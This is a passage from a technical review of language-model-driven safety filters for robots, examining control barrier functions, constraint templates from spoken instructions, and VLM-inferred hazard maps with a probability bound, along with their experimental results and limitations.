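Brunke and colleagues assume that the filter controls the speed of each joint and can stop the hand instantly. Unlike the cart, the hand therefore needs no room to brake, so the margin can serve directly as the barrier function. A real arm can't change speed instantly, but a lower-level controller can follow the speed commands closely if the movement is slow enough.

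### How strictly the filter treats each answer

The filter finds joint speeds *u* as close as possible to the commanded speeds *uₙ* by solving a quadratic program 45 times a second:

minimize ‖u − uₙ‖² + w·L(u)

subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for every constraint

The inequality is the continuous-time version of the barrier condition, and α is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. The same form of inequality covers the language model's spatial constraints, collisions with objects, self-collisions, and joint limits. The language model's three kinds of answer enter the program in different places.

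The filter treats spatial relationships as hard constraints. When the hand reaches the edge of the column, *h* is zero, and the filter rejects every movement that would take the hand further in, however urgent the command.

"Caution" leaves the column where it is and changes α, so that the hand has to approach the edge more slowly. In a demonstration with books and a cup of water, Brunke and colleagues used α(h) = h² for normal movement and α(h) = h²/4 for cautious movement. To see what this means in centimetres, take a column with both ε values equal to 1 that extends 20 cm from its centre to its side, and a cup that moves straight towards it at mid-height. Then h = (x/0.2)² − 1, where *x* is the distance from the centre in metres, and the condition gives these speed limits:

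| Distance from the edge | h | Normal limit | Cautious limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 3.00 | 45 cm/s | 11 cm/s |
| 10 cm | 1.25 | 10 cm/s | 2.6 cm/s |
| 5 cm | 0.56 | 2.5 cm/s | 0.6 cm/s |

Moving from 20 cm to 5 cm takes at least 1.4 seconds normally and 5.8 seconds with caution. The limit applies only to movement towards the edge, so a cup that passes alongside the laptop at a constant distance can go as fast as before. This doesn't fully match what a person would mean by being careful near a laptop.

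Caution also slows the approach to the object itself, because the filter uses the same answer in its collision constraints. In the demonstration with the books, however, Brunke and colleagues set the level of caution by hand to compare two runs with the same column. The recorded speeds confirm that the parameter works, but the comparison does not test whether the language model correctly identifies where caution is needed.

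The filter enforces the orientation constraint least strictly. Brunke and colleagues first write it as a hard limit on how far the hand may turn from its orientation at pick-up. In the filter, they replace this limit with a penalty, *w·L(u)*, so that the program is less likely to have no solution. One part of the penalty grows with the deviation from the original orientation and the other with the speed of rotation. The weight *w* is zero when the arm holds nothing that could spill.

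A penalty reduces rotation without ruling it out. In a simplified case with one joint and only the penalty on speed, the program minimizes (u − uₙ)² + wu², and the solution is

u = uₙ / (1 + w)

With w = 3, the hand turns at a quarter of the commanded speed, so an operator who keeps turning can still empty the cup. The part that penalizes deviation pulls the hand back towards its original orientation, but a strong enough command can outweigh that too. The filter therefore doesn't guarantee that the cup stays upright. The penalty also applies equally to all directions of rotation, so it discourages turning the cup about its vertical axis, even though that wouldn't spill anything.

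With the penalty active for a cup of water, the median rotation speed was 75% lower than for a dry sponge. This is a large effect, but rotation speed measures spilling only indirectly, because a cup that tips over slowly still spills. The largest tilt angle would have been more informative.

The filter solves for a new command only 45 times a second, which also weakens the guarantee slightly. The proof of forward invariance assumes that the filter enforces the inequality at every instant, but a real filter holds each command for 22 milliseconds. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for barrier filters in general and finds that it is worst in states where the action has little immediate effect on the barrier, because the inequality then allows almost any command. In one simulation of a drone, a filter that ran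 a thousand times a second still let the system leave the safe set. A follow-up, *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024), derives an upper bound on the time between solutions that keeps the system safe. For the cup in the example above, the error is small. At 5 cm from the edge, the cup may approach at no more than 2.5 cm/s, so it moves at most about half a millimetre between solutions.

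### Forty trajectories per method

Brunke and colleagues compared three methods on the real arm: no filter, a geometric filter that enforced only collision avoidance and joint limits, and the full semantic filter. They used eight combinations of scene and held object, with five remotely steered trajectories for each, or 40 per method. The table gives the average share of time steps in which the arm violated any constraint.

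| Objects on the table | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Nothing | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Cup of water | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
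| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The geometric filter prevented all violations with the dry sponge and the empty hand. With the candle and the knife, and with the cup over the books or laptop, it let the hand enter regions that the language model had forbidden. The size of these percentages means little, because it depends on how long the operator kept the hand inside a forbidden region, and a cup can do as much damage crossing the laptop in one second as staying above it for ten.

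Brunke and colleagues counted only violations of the constraints that the system had generated, and the semantic filter behind the zeros in the last column enforced those same constraints. If GPT-4o had failed to return (laptop, above), the operator could have held the cup over the keyboard for the whole trajectory, and the table would still have shown 0%. The result is good evidence that the superquadrics and the quadratic program work on a real arm. Avoiding harm also requires the right constraints, and the only evidence about those comes from the separate test of the prompts.

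The table may overstate how much harm the semantic filter prevented. About two in five of the model's constraints in the prompt test were needless. If the robot experiments contained needless constraints too, some of the geometric filter's "violations" were harmless movements.

A better test would count harms that someone has defined independently of the model. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, using simulated mobile robots in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. They designed the tasks, so they knew which areas were off limits, such as the space behind a line of traffic cones. In one system they tested, a language model wrote the safety rules before the robot entered the building, and a barrier filter enforced them. This system succeeded in only 16.6% of the tasks in which the nominal controller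 headed for a forbidden area. Across all 60 trials, including safe tasks, 43.3% failed because the rules did not fit the situation and 1.7% because the system located something wrongly. None failed because the filter did not enforce a rule. A count of violated rules would have shown no enforcement failures, even though the robot kept entering places it should have avoided.

The 16.6% isn't an estimate of how Brunke and colleagues' method would perform, even though Ravichandran and colleagues group it with methods that fix their rules in advance. Brunke and colleagues query the language model after mapping the actual scene, so the model is given the objects that are there, such as a laptop on the table. In the simulated buildings, the model had to predict what the robot might find.

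### The cost of needless constraints

A missed hazard can ruin a laptop, while a needless constraint usually wastes time or space. For a safety filter, 60% precision with 99% recall is therefore much better than the reverse. But at 60% precision, a robot collects two needless constraints for every three correct ones, and the waste is still considerable.

The effect of a needless constraint depends on its type. At the demonstration's settings, needless caution near a book makes the approach take four times as long. A needless ban on rotation makes it harder for the arm to reach around things. A needless "above" constraint closes off the whole column over an object, so the arm has to carry its load around the object instead of over it. A row of such columns may leave no way across the table, and each additional constraint makes it more likely that no movement satisfies them all. Brunke and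 colleagues report one precision score for all the types together, so it's unclear which type of needless constraint is most common.

Brunke and colleagues had the arm move a dry sponge and then a cup of water across a crowded table with 17 objects, using a simple motion controller that took none of the constraints into account. The arm carried the sponge over the laptop, but it moved the cup slowly around the laptop to the other side. This demonstration shows that the constraints need not block a task, though it can't show how often they would.

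Brunke and colleagues also ran a small study in which people steered the arm to collect training data. In a task that involved moving a bottle, operators completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and constraint violations fell from 5% of the time to zero. The filter evidently did not slow this task down, and operators may even work faster when they can leave the safety checks to it. The difference of 12 transports is hard to interpret because the paper does not report the number of participants or how much the results varied. A person can also see that the filter is resisting and choose another route, so the result may not carry over to automatic policies.

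### Learned policies in a kitchen

Brunke and colleagues next replaced the operator with diffusion policies, neural networks that learn movements from human demonstrations and generate them by removing noise from random numbers step by step. They trained policies for five transport tasks in a real kitchen, each with a different hazard:

- a metal cup inside a microwave, which could cause a fire
- a plastic box on a stove, which could release toxic fumes
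- a bottle of water close to an egg, which could break the egg
- a pressurized spray can on a stove, which could explode
- a fork close to a power strip, which could cause an electric shock

The researchers ran five trials for each hazard and plotted the values of the semantic barrier. With the geometric filter, the values fell below zero, meaning that the policies took objects into forbidden regions. With the semantic filter, the values did not fall below zero. These trials extend the results to more varied hazards and to commands that no person corrects along the way, but they again measure whether the robot obeys the constraints. The constraints themselves may not match the danger. For example, the spatial constraint that keeps a spray can off a stove applies whether the stove is on or off, although a can on a cold stove is not about to explode.

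The kitchen tests do not include a task success rate. For the microwave and the stove, completing the task might be what the filter has to prevent. But a policy that carries a bottle past an egg should still deliver the bottle, and a filter can make this harder by pushing the arm into positions that the demonstrations never covered.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured this effect on the same type of arm. A diffusion policy had to sort blocks into a box while a person reached for other blocks on the table. With no filter, it finished the task in 77% of trials but violated the safety constraints in every one. With a barrier filter, it finished in 43%, because the filter often pushed the arm away from the person into unfamiliar positions from which the policy could not recover. With a filter that slows or stops the arm along its intended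 path, it finished in 80%.

The kitchen hazards do not move, so the loss there may be smaller or larger than in the sorting task. Braking would not solve the problem either. An arm that stops for a person can continue once the person moves away, but one that stops at the column over a laptop will stay there indefinitely. Römer and colleagues designed their filter for moving obstacles and leave static ones, which would require planning a new path, to future work.

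### A scene that stands still

The system assumes that only the robot moves things. When the arm puts the cup down, the cup's constraints switch off, and picking up a candle brings in a different set. But the map of the other objects stays the same. If someone slides the laptop 30 cm to the left after the camera has recorded the scene, the column stays over bare table and the laptop is unprotected. If someone puts down a phone later, it has no column.

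Brunke and colleagues also assume they know the shapes of the arm and the objects it carries. The semantic constraints apply to a single point, the hand's position, so a wide tray of glasses could extend over the laptop while that point stays outside the column, unless the designer enlarges the column to allow for the tray.

They name changing environments as a direction for future work, and their laboratory already had part of a solution for mobile robots. According to the laboratory's project page, *Semantic Control for Robotics*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues built a navigation system in 2024 that updates its map while the robot drives. The system estimates how consistent each object has been over time and uses that estimate in the barrier function, so the robot can adapt when objects appear, disappear or move. To do the same on a kitchen table, the arm would also need new answers from the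 language model whenever a new kind of object appeared.

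## Spoken instructions compiled into a constraint template

Feng and colleagues' wheeled robot accepts instructions at any time, as Santos and colleagues' robot does, but Brunke and colleagues' arm can't be given a new restriction during a task. Instructions to Feng and colleagues' robot can limit its speed as well as its route. GPT-4o translates the text of each instruction into a short template, a perception program finds the object named in the template, and a predictive filter enforces the constraint.

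### A form with five fields

GPT-4o receives the instruction, a definition of the form, a description of what the robot can do, and several worked examples. The table shows how it could fill in the form, with illustrative numbers, if a nurse told a delivery robot to "be quiet around the bed".

| Field | Meaning | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| type | kind of constraint | intent |
| obj | object it refers to | bed |
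| buffer | distance from the object | 1 m |
| vel max | highest speed | 0.3 m/s |
| angular vel max | highest turning rate | 0.5 rad/s |

The form has no field for noise, so GPT-4o has to express "quiet" as a speed limit near the bed. "Keep 0.25 m away from cars" needs less interpretation because it already contains the object and the buffer. Another test instruction, "Fruits can fall from the trees", only states a fact, so GPT-4o has to infer that falling fruit is a hazard and that the robot should stay out from under the trees.

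If an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another, GPT-4o is supposed to ask the user to clarify. Otherwise the form is added to a list of active constraints. The list has a maximum length, so once it is full, the robot must drop an old constraint to add a new one.

The perception program finds the object by combining two segmentation models, ClipSeg and Mask2Former. ClipSeg accepts any phrase but draws rough outlines. Mask2Former's outlines are accurate, but it can't match them to a free phrase, so the program keeps the ones that overlap sufficiently with the ClipSeg region. The program then uses the depth image to place them in the room, merges the results from successive images, and projects them onto the floor. The projection of a table covers the floor under the tabletop, so "don't go beneath the table" becomes an ordinary forbidden area.

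### Distances and speeds in one margin

Let *d* be the distance from the robot to the object's area on the floor, counted as negative inside it, and let *v* and *ω* be the robot's speed and turning rate. The three kinds of constraint then have these margin functions:

- exclusion zone: h = d − buffer
- speed limit everywhere: h = min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω)
- speed limit inside a region: h = max(d − buffer, min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω))

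The third function takes a maximum because the robot can comply in two ways, by staying outside the region or by moving slowly enough. One positive margin is sufficient. With the illustrative numbers for the bed, and a robot that drives straight, the function gives:

| Distance from bed | Speed | Distance margin | Speed margin | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 | −0.7 | 1 (allowed) |
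| 0.5 m | 1 m/s | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 (forbidden) |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 m/s | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 (allowed) |

A minimum would instead require the robot to stay a metre from the bed and also to drive slowly everywhere else.

Feng and colleagues print the third function differently, with the buffer subtracted from the whole maximum. As printed, the function would turn the speed limit into an exclusion zone, because even a stationary robot has a speed margin of only 0.3, which becomes negative after subtracting a buffer of 1. They presumably meant to subtract the buffer from the distance alone, as above.

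When there are several constraints, the combined margin is the smallest of their margins, because the robot has to obey all of them. If the robot passes the bed at 0.2 m/s but is 5 cm inside the edge of a forbidden rug, the margins are 0.1 and −0.05. The minimum is −0.05, so the state is forbidden. The minimum also includes the distance to walls and furniture.

These margins mix metres with metres per second. The filter compares their sizes, so it treats driving 0.1 m/s below a speed limit as equivalent to being 10 cm from a wall. The mixed units don't affect which states count as failures, since that depends only on the margin's sign.

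### Fifty random variations

The filter has to find the sequence of actions whose lowest margin is highest. Feng and colleagues approximate this search by random sampling:

1. The program starts from the safest sequence it found at the previous step.
2. It generates 50 random variations and simulates the robot's motion for each.
3. It records the lowest margin along each simulated path and keeps the sequence with the highest one.
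4. It repeats the second and third steps once, starting from the sequence it kept.

The lowest margin of the final sequence is the robot's safety score, and the sequence's first action is the backup.

The switching filter simulates the result of the nominal action. If the margin stays above 0.25, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it uses the backup. The threshold matches the robot's radius of 0.25 m, which makes sense for distances but not for speeds. With a speed limit of 0.3 m/s near the bed, the filter would trigger at just 0.05 m/s.

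The blending filter tries 25 preset actions and calculates the safety score that each would lead to. It discards the actions that reduce the score too much, then chooses the remaining one closest to the nominal action. If none remains, it uses the backup. An action passes if

V̂(after the action) − V̂(now) ≥ −γ V̂(now)

This is the barrier condition in discrete time. Normally γ is at most 1, but Feng and colleagues set it to 5. With a current score of 0.5, the inequality as printed would allow an action that lowers the score to −2. A value of 5 makes more sense as a rate per second, which is how Borquez and colleagues use γ in continuous time. The robot receives 20 commands a second, so under that reading its score could fall by at most a quarter of its current value between commands.

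The switching filter takes 2 ms on average and the blending filter 10 ms, both well within the 50 ms between commands. Feng and colleagues found that blending gave smoother speeds under instructions such as "move slowly near the bed" but made less difference for exclusion zones. The switching filter's threshold may be part of the reason.

### Why the search gives no lasting guarantee

Feng and colleagues give up the formal guarantee of continued safety because the filter simulates only a short period and samples at random.

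The short horizon causes little trouble for their robot. In simulation, it drives at up to 1.5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², so it can stop within half a second and 38 cm. But the chosen sequence does not have to end in a terminal set, whereas *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) requires every backup plan to end in one.

Random sampling can also miss a safe sequence. If one variation in ten is safe, the chance that all 50 samples are unsafe is about 0.5%, but if only one in fifty is safe, the chance rises to 36%. Starting from the previous solution makes such failures less likely. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) describes the same weakness in sampling-based controllers generally.

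Later work offers a partial remedy. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) stores its last safe action sequence and plays the next action from it when it can't approve a new one, so an unlucky set of samples makes the filter more restrictive rather than less safe. Unlike Feng and colleagues' method, *DualGuard MPPI* (2025) applies a precomputed reachability value function to every sampled sequence and to the final result. This keeps the robot safe with respect to the known failure set, but a new spoken instruction would make the value function out of date.

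Similarly, a stored plan is safe only for the constraints that were active when the filter made it. If someone forbids the carpet while the robot is standing on it, every plan starts in the failure set.

### Results by type of instruction

Feng and colleagues tested 22 instructions in simulated homes, gardens and other buildings, with five trials each. The robot received every instruction at the start and had 35 seconds to reach its goal. Success means it arrived without violating any constraint, while semantic safety means only that it obeyed the instruction. The table covers the instructions that go beyond avoiding an object. The last column gives the success of a robot with the same kind of filter but no semantic constraints.

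| Type of instruction | Trials | Success | Semantic safety | Success, geometry only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath an object | 25 | 92% | 100% | 52% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Move slowly | 30 | 90% | 93% | 10% |
| Combination | 15 | 73% | 93% | 20% |
| Vague intent | 10 | 60% | 100% | 0% |

For the vague instructions, the robot never violated the constraint but reached its goal in only six of ten trials. In two of the four failures, the region marked as forbidden was too large and blocked the way. In the other two, the filter kept overriding the planner even though a path existed. A robot that never moves would score 100% on semantic safety, so that score alone is a poor measure of success. Ten trials of two instructions are too few to estimate either the safety rate or the success rate precisely.

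Across all 22 instructions, the robot violated the semantic constraint in three of 110 trials. Two violations occurred with "move slowly" instructions and one with a combination. The planner already chose routes around the forbidden regions, so the high scores for those regions are not solely due to the filter. The planner did not account for speed limits, so the "move slowly" results are better evidence of the filter's effect.

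The researchers also tested the translation separately by giving GPT-4o twelve of the instructions five times each. It filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, which is better than submitting a wrong form. Twelve instructions are a small sample, though, and the correct speed for a phrase such as "be extra careful near stairs" is hard to determine.

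### Outlines instead of rectangles

Feng and colleagues compared their perception program with the one from Santos and colleagues, which marks hazards with rectangles from the OWLv2 detector. They replaced Santos and colleagues' Hamilton-Jacobi filter with their own predictive filter, so the comparison tests how the two systems locate hazards and can't show which filter is better. It also leaves out the seconds that Santos and colleagues' original system needed to update its value function.

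| Instruction | Measure | Outlines | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object | Semantic safety | 100% | 70% |
| Avoid an object | Timeout, region too large | 5% | 45% |
| Don't go beneath an object | Semantic safety | 100% | 96% |
| Don't go beneath an object | Timeout, region too large | 0% | 16% |

The rectangles often blocked paths that were free. In a yard, for instance, the rectangle around a tree closed off the safe passages beside it. Santos and colleagues had anticipated this problem and recommended outlining objects pixel by pixel.

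Feng and colleagues mainly discuss the timeouts, but the 70% is more worrying for safety, because it means the robot with the rectangles entered the area it was supposed to avoid in six of 20 trials. The rectangles must have been too large in some trials, and in others they must have missed part of the hazard or appeared too late.

The researchers then told a real TurtleBot in a cluttered office, "Don't go under the standing desk." With only geometric constraints, the robot tried to take the shortcut under the desk. With the rectangles, it ran out of time. With the outlines, it went around the desk and reached its goal. Reflective monitors disturbed the depth camera and the robot's position estimate drifted, but neither problem stopped it from avoiding the desk.

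One office run is weak evidence of how often such errors matter, and the simulations exclude them by giving the robot perfect sensors and its exact position. Feng and colleagues name several failures that can occur outside the simulator. An ambiguous instruction can produce the wrong constraint, and a missed detection leaves the hazard out of the failure set. Drift moves the forbidden region away from the real object, which can leave part of the hazard exposed and block harmless floor beside it. An oversized outline can make the robot freeze. Slow perception is also a problem when an obstacle appears suddenly.

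### What fits on the form

The main advantage of a fixed form is that a person can read it before the robot acts on it. A nurse who sees "bed, 1 m, 0.3 m/s" can tell whether GPT-4o picked the right object and ask for a lower speed. Software can also reject impossible values, such as a negative speed limit. A learned filter that takes the instruction directly as text has no such intermediate result to check.

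However, the form can express only distances, speeds and turning rates. It has no field for conditions such as "only while the baby is asleep", for how hard the robot may push a door, or for what it is carrying. It also has no field for noise, so a robot could stay within every limit and still wake the patient. Engineers can add fields, and Feng and colleagues suggest force limits and fragile objects as topics for future work on manipulation. Until then, GPT-4o has to translate instructions like these into the existing fields or ask about them.

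Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) deal with missing categories more explicitly in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. Their system, SafeGate, checks commands before a robot carries them out. A language model lists the hazards in a command, and a program matches each one to a template written by people. The researchers acknowledge that no library of templates can cover every hazard in a home. If a hazard matches no template, SafeGate holds back the command and prompts the user to create one.

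In a test with 230 commands, SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. GPT-4o without templates also accepted no unsafe commands, but it accepted only 51.8% of the safe ones. SafeGate used GPT-4o too, so the added structure accounts for the improvement. However, the researchers wrote the initial templates themselves, and these may suit their benchmark better than an unfamiliar home.

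The structure made SafeGate less likely to ask the user about ambiguous commands, even though asking was the right response. GPT-4o alone asked about 91.3% of them, and SafeGate asked about only 28.3%. Obi and colleagues say that SafeGate can resolve some of the ambiguity through structured reasoning, but concede that this behaviour needs more work. A similar problem could affect Feng and colleagues' form, because a completed entry such as "0.3 m/s" looks the same whether the user gave the number or GPT-4o guessed it.

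## Rules inferred from the camera image, with a probability bound

In CORE, Ravichandran and colleagues' system for mobile robots, a VLM receives the camera image every few seconds while the robot drives and writes down which regions are unsafe. The robot starts without a map, a list of rules or any instructions about what to avoid. CORE therefore has to infer from a yellow sign that the floor nearby is slippery, whereas Feng and colleagues' robot needs an instruction before it slows down near a bed. Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a bound on the probability that the robot ever enters a hazard the VLM has overlooked.

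### From a sign to a stretch of floor

The VLM is Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Its prompt describes five general categories: solid obstacles, objects that imply danger nearby, people and other things to keep a distance from, objects arranged to mean "do not enter", and surfaces meant for travel. The prompt doesn't mention wet-floor signs. The model first writes a short justification, then a list of predicates, each combining an object with one of four spatial operators.

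| Predicate | Region | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ON(floor) | the surface itself | safe if meant for travel |
| NEAR(table) | the object itself | unsafe |
| AROUND(wet_floor_sign) | the object and its surroundings | unsafe |
| BETWEEN(traffic_cone) | the area spanned by several objects | unsafe if they block a path |

For a hospital corridor with a wet-floor sign, a correct answer lists AROUND(wet_floor_sign) as unsafe and ON(floor) as safe. A segmentation model, SAM 3, then outlines the sign in the image, and a program widens the outline with a 50-pixel window. The program uses the depth image to project the widened region onto a floor grid with 20 cm cells.

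The widening is applied in the image, so its size in metres depends on the distance from the camera. If the window adds 25 pixels on each side, that is about 64 cm at 7 m from the simulated camera but only 27 cm at 3 m. Neither width depends on how far the water has spread.

### A vote in every cell

For each cell, the system counts how often it has marked the cell safe and how often unsafe. The share of safe sightings is the cell's estimated probability of being safe, and the system compares this estimate with a threshold to decide whether the robot may enter. With three safe sightings and one unsafe sighting, the estimate is 0.75, so under a threshold of 0.7 the cell counts as safe despite the one sighting of the hazard. The experiments used a threshold of 0.5, so two safe sightings were enough to outweigh an unsafe one.

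The vote can cancel an isolated false alarm, but in the experiments noisy depth measurements still put "ghost obstacles" on the map that blocked the robot during safe tasks. The vote also gives equal weight to false alarms and missed hazards. With a threshold of 0.8, one unsafe sighting in four would close the cell, but more paths would be blocked.

When the VLM overlooks the sign, it may list the floor as safe, and that error counts as a vote for entering. In one hospital trial, the sign was visible in the image, but the VLM listed only a trash can and a table as unsafe and marked the floor as safe.

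The barrier function *h* is the distance from the robot to the edge of the safe cells, counted as negative outside them. The filter enforces the barrier condition in the form

dh/dt ≥ −0.25 h

In continuous time, this lets the robot approach the edge at up to 25 cm/s when it is 1 m away and up to 10 cm/s when it is 40 cm away. If the robot is moving at its top speed of 35 cm/s, the filter starts to slow it 1.4 m before the edge.

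### An update must not catch the robot inside a hazard

A barrier condition keeps a robot inside a set if it starts there. CORE changes the set during the drive, so Ravichandran and colleagues assume that an update never declares the robot's current position unsafe. This holds only if the camera captures the hazard and the VLM names it before the robot reaches the edge.

The VLM takes 4.37 seconds on average to answer, or about 14 queries a minute, and grounding the answer takes another 0.75 seconds. At top speed the robot covers 1.8 m over both steps, or about 3.3 m if the sign comes into view just after a query has started. The program uses only depth measurements between 3 and 7 m from the robot, because closer objects obstruct the view and more distant measurements are poor. A sign visible from 7 m therefore leaves enough room, but a sign around a corner 2.5 m away is too close to record.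 The assumption can fail even when the VLM makes no mistake, for instance if a forklift drives up to the robot.

*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) checks this condition instead of assuming it. In the paper's simulations, a VLM predicts how objects near a four-legged robot will fall or roll. The filter accepts a new prediction only if the robot's present state lies in the updated safe set and the optimization still has a solution. Otherwise it keeps the previous prediction while that remains valid, then switches to an emergency response, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge does not certify safety. The check can detect that a warning came too late, but the robot will still lack the distance it needed to respond safely.

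### Does the filter always find an action?

Ravichandran and colleagues argue that the optimization always has a solution. This is true for their robot model, in which the action sets the velocity directly. If the action is zero, the robot stands still, *h* doesn't change, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ −0.25 *h*, which holds whenever *h* is zero or positive. Standing still also satisfies the conditions for all hazards at once. But if an update puts the robot outside the safe set, −0.25 *h* is positive and standing still no longer satisfies the condition, so the claim depends on the assumption about updates.

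The theory behind CORE covers a wider class of systems, called control-affine, whose motion has the form

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)u

Here *f* describes how the state changes without any input. It isn't zero for a robot with momentum, such as the cart from the first section, because the robot keeps moving when the action is zero. If the barrier is the distance *d* to the puddle, the condition becomes −v ≥ −0.25 d. At 2 m and 1 m/s, the condition is −1 ≥ −0.5, which is false, and the filter can't make it true because the braking action doesn't appear in it. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, show the same problem for a car that follows another car. They solve it by applying the barrier idea repeatedly, to the distance and then to its rate of change, until the acceleration appears in the condition.

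Even then, the brakes may be too weak to satisfy it. The barrier d − v²/(2a) avoids this problem for the cart, because full braking always satisfies its condition inside the safe set. But *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) describes a cruise-control problem in which a constraint based on the minimum braking distance still conflicted with the car's control limits, so the quadratic program had no solution.

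None of this matters much for a robot walking at 0.35 m/s, because it can stop almost immediately. Ravichandran and colleagues say high-speed driving would need a more detailed model and a more complex controller.

### How the probability bound works

The filter can only keep the robot out of regions on its map, so the bound concerns unsafe regions that the VLM has not yet detected. The derivation of the bound has five steps.

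1. A detection function *m(r)* gives a lower limit on the probability that one observation reveals an unsafe region at distance *r*. It falls with distance and is zero beyond the sensor's range.
2. A share γ of the permitted risk δ is set aside for contexts in which *m* is wrong, for example because the model never understands what a certain sign means.
3. A danger index c/(r + ℓ) rises as the distance *r* to the nearest undetected unsafe region shrinks. With the values Ravichandran and colleagues chose, c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1 m, the index is 0.24 at 4 m, 0.91 at 1 m and 10 at contact.
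4. Each observation that finds nothing makes a nearby undetected hazard less likely. After *k* such observations, the weight of a hazard at distance *r* has shrunk by the factor (1 − m(r))ᵏ, so the expected index falls. The robot must collect enough observations to keep the expected index at or below c(δ − γ)/ℓ.
5. Ville's inequality turns this limit into a probability.

*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) explains the inequality and uses it for robots subject to random disturbances. The inequality applies to nonnegative supermartingales, which are quantities that never fall below zero and, given everything that has happened so far, are not expected to rise. An example is the money held by a gambler who can't go into debt and whose games are fair or unfavourable. If she starts with 1 coin, the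 probability that she ever holds 10 is at most one in ten.

For δ = 0.1 and γ = 0, the limit on the expected index is 1, and the index at contact is 10. The probability of ever reaching contact is therefore at most 10%. In general, it is at most δ − γ in the contexts where the detection function is valid. Adding the share γ for the other contexts gives

P(the robot ever enters an undetected unsafe region) ≤ (δ − γ) + γ = δ

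Ravichandran and colleagues limit the robot's speed so that it can make several observations as it drives, because stopping for them before each movement would make it drive in jerks. They consider the worst case, in which the robot heads straight for an undetected hazard 4 m away. At 0.35 m/s it takes 11.4 seconds to get there, enough time for three observations at about 3 seconds each. The VLM identified 85% of the unsafe regions in a set of test images, and they lower this rate to 75% to allow for sampling error. They report a certificate for δ = 0.1, meaning that at least 90% of trajectories should be safe.

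### How far the 90% can be trusted

The certified risk cannot be lower than the probability that every observation misses the hazard. If each observation has a 25% chance of missing it, the probability that three independent observations all miss is 0.25³, or 1.6%. But the measured time per answer was over 4 seconds, not 3, so the robot gets only two complete answers in 4 m of travel. The probability that both miss is 6.3% if they are independent, which is still below 10%, whereas with a single answer it would be 25%.

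The vote in the grid weakens the bound further. In the theorem, one successful observation is enough to detect a hazard, but with a threshold of 0.5 and one vote per answer, the grid needs at least two answers out of three to mark the cell as unsafe. At a detection rate of 75%, this fails 15.6% of the time, which is more than the certified 10%. The segmentation runs more often than the VLM, so one answer may produce several votes, but those votes repeat the same judgment.

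The last step of the proof also needs more than a limit on the average index at each moment. Suppose that at every step, independently of the past, the index has a 10% probability of being 10 and is otherwise 0. Its average is always 1, yet the probability that it reaches 10 at least once in 20 steps is 88%. A supermartingale can't behave like this, because once it reaches 0 it has to stay there. Ravichandran and colleagues say their controllers have the supermartingale property, but their calculation covers only one approach to one hazard. On a longer drive, every new hazard starts a new approach. If the robot has an independent 1.6% probability of entering each hazard, the probability that it enters at least one of ten is about 15%.

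Cosner and colleagues bound the risk only for a fixed number of steps. They point out that over unlimited time, a system with unbounded random disturbances will certainly leave any bounded set, because a large enough disturbance will eventually occur. CORE's theorem has no time limit. Its 90% figure is more convincing for one approach to one hazard than for a working day in a hospital.

### Frames that share a mistake

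Successive camera frames show nearly the same scene, so a model that misreads one may well misread the next. Ravichandran and colleagues address this by choosing a cautious detection function and by setting γ aside for contexts the model never understands. In the main text they assign a third of the permitted risk to γ, but in the appendix, which contains the actual calculation, they set γ to zero and describe this choice as not conservative. They also consider the opposite extreme, in which the VLM never recognizes a quarter of all hazards and always recognizes the rest. The guarantee then drops to 75% however many images the robot takes.

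The table shows how quickly the benefit of repeated observations disappears in the cases in between. The average detection rate is always 75%, but the share of hazards the model never recognizes varies.

| Never recognized | Detection rate for the rest | Risk after three observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 79% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 83% | 10.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 25% |

If the model never recognizes one hazard in ten, the 10% target is already out of reach.

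Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, give a reason to expect some errors to persist. They showed three VLMs, including a smaller version of Gemma 3, pairs of images that differed only in one detail that made a request unsafe. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image to be safe, it still answered a question about that detail correctly, so it had perceived the detail but misjudged what it meant. Although a closer or sharper image can correct errors of perception, it may not correct these errors of judgment. The benchmark's images and requests differ from a robot's camera stream, so the proportion may be different for a robot.

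The errors in CORE's own failures didn't persist in every frame, but a handful of cases can't show that they were independent. In the scene where the VLM overlooked the wet-floor sign, it gave correct constraints in the other four trials, which started from different positions. In the failures caused by wrong rules, the VLM did go on to give correct answers, but too late.

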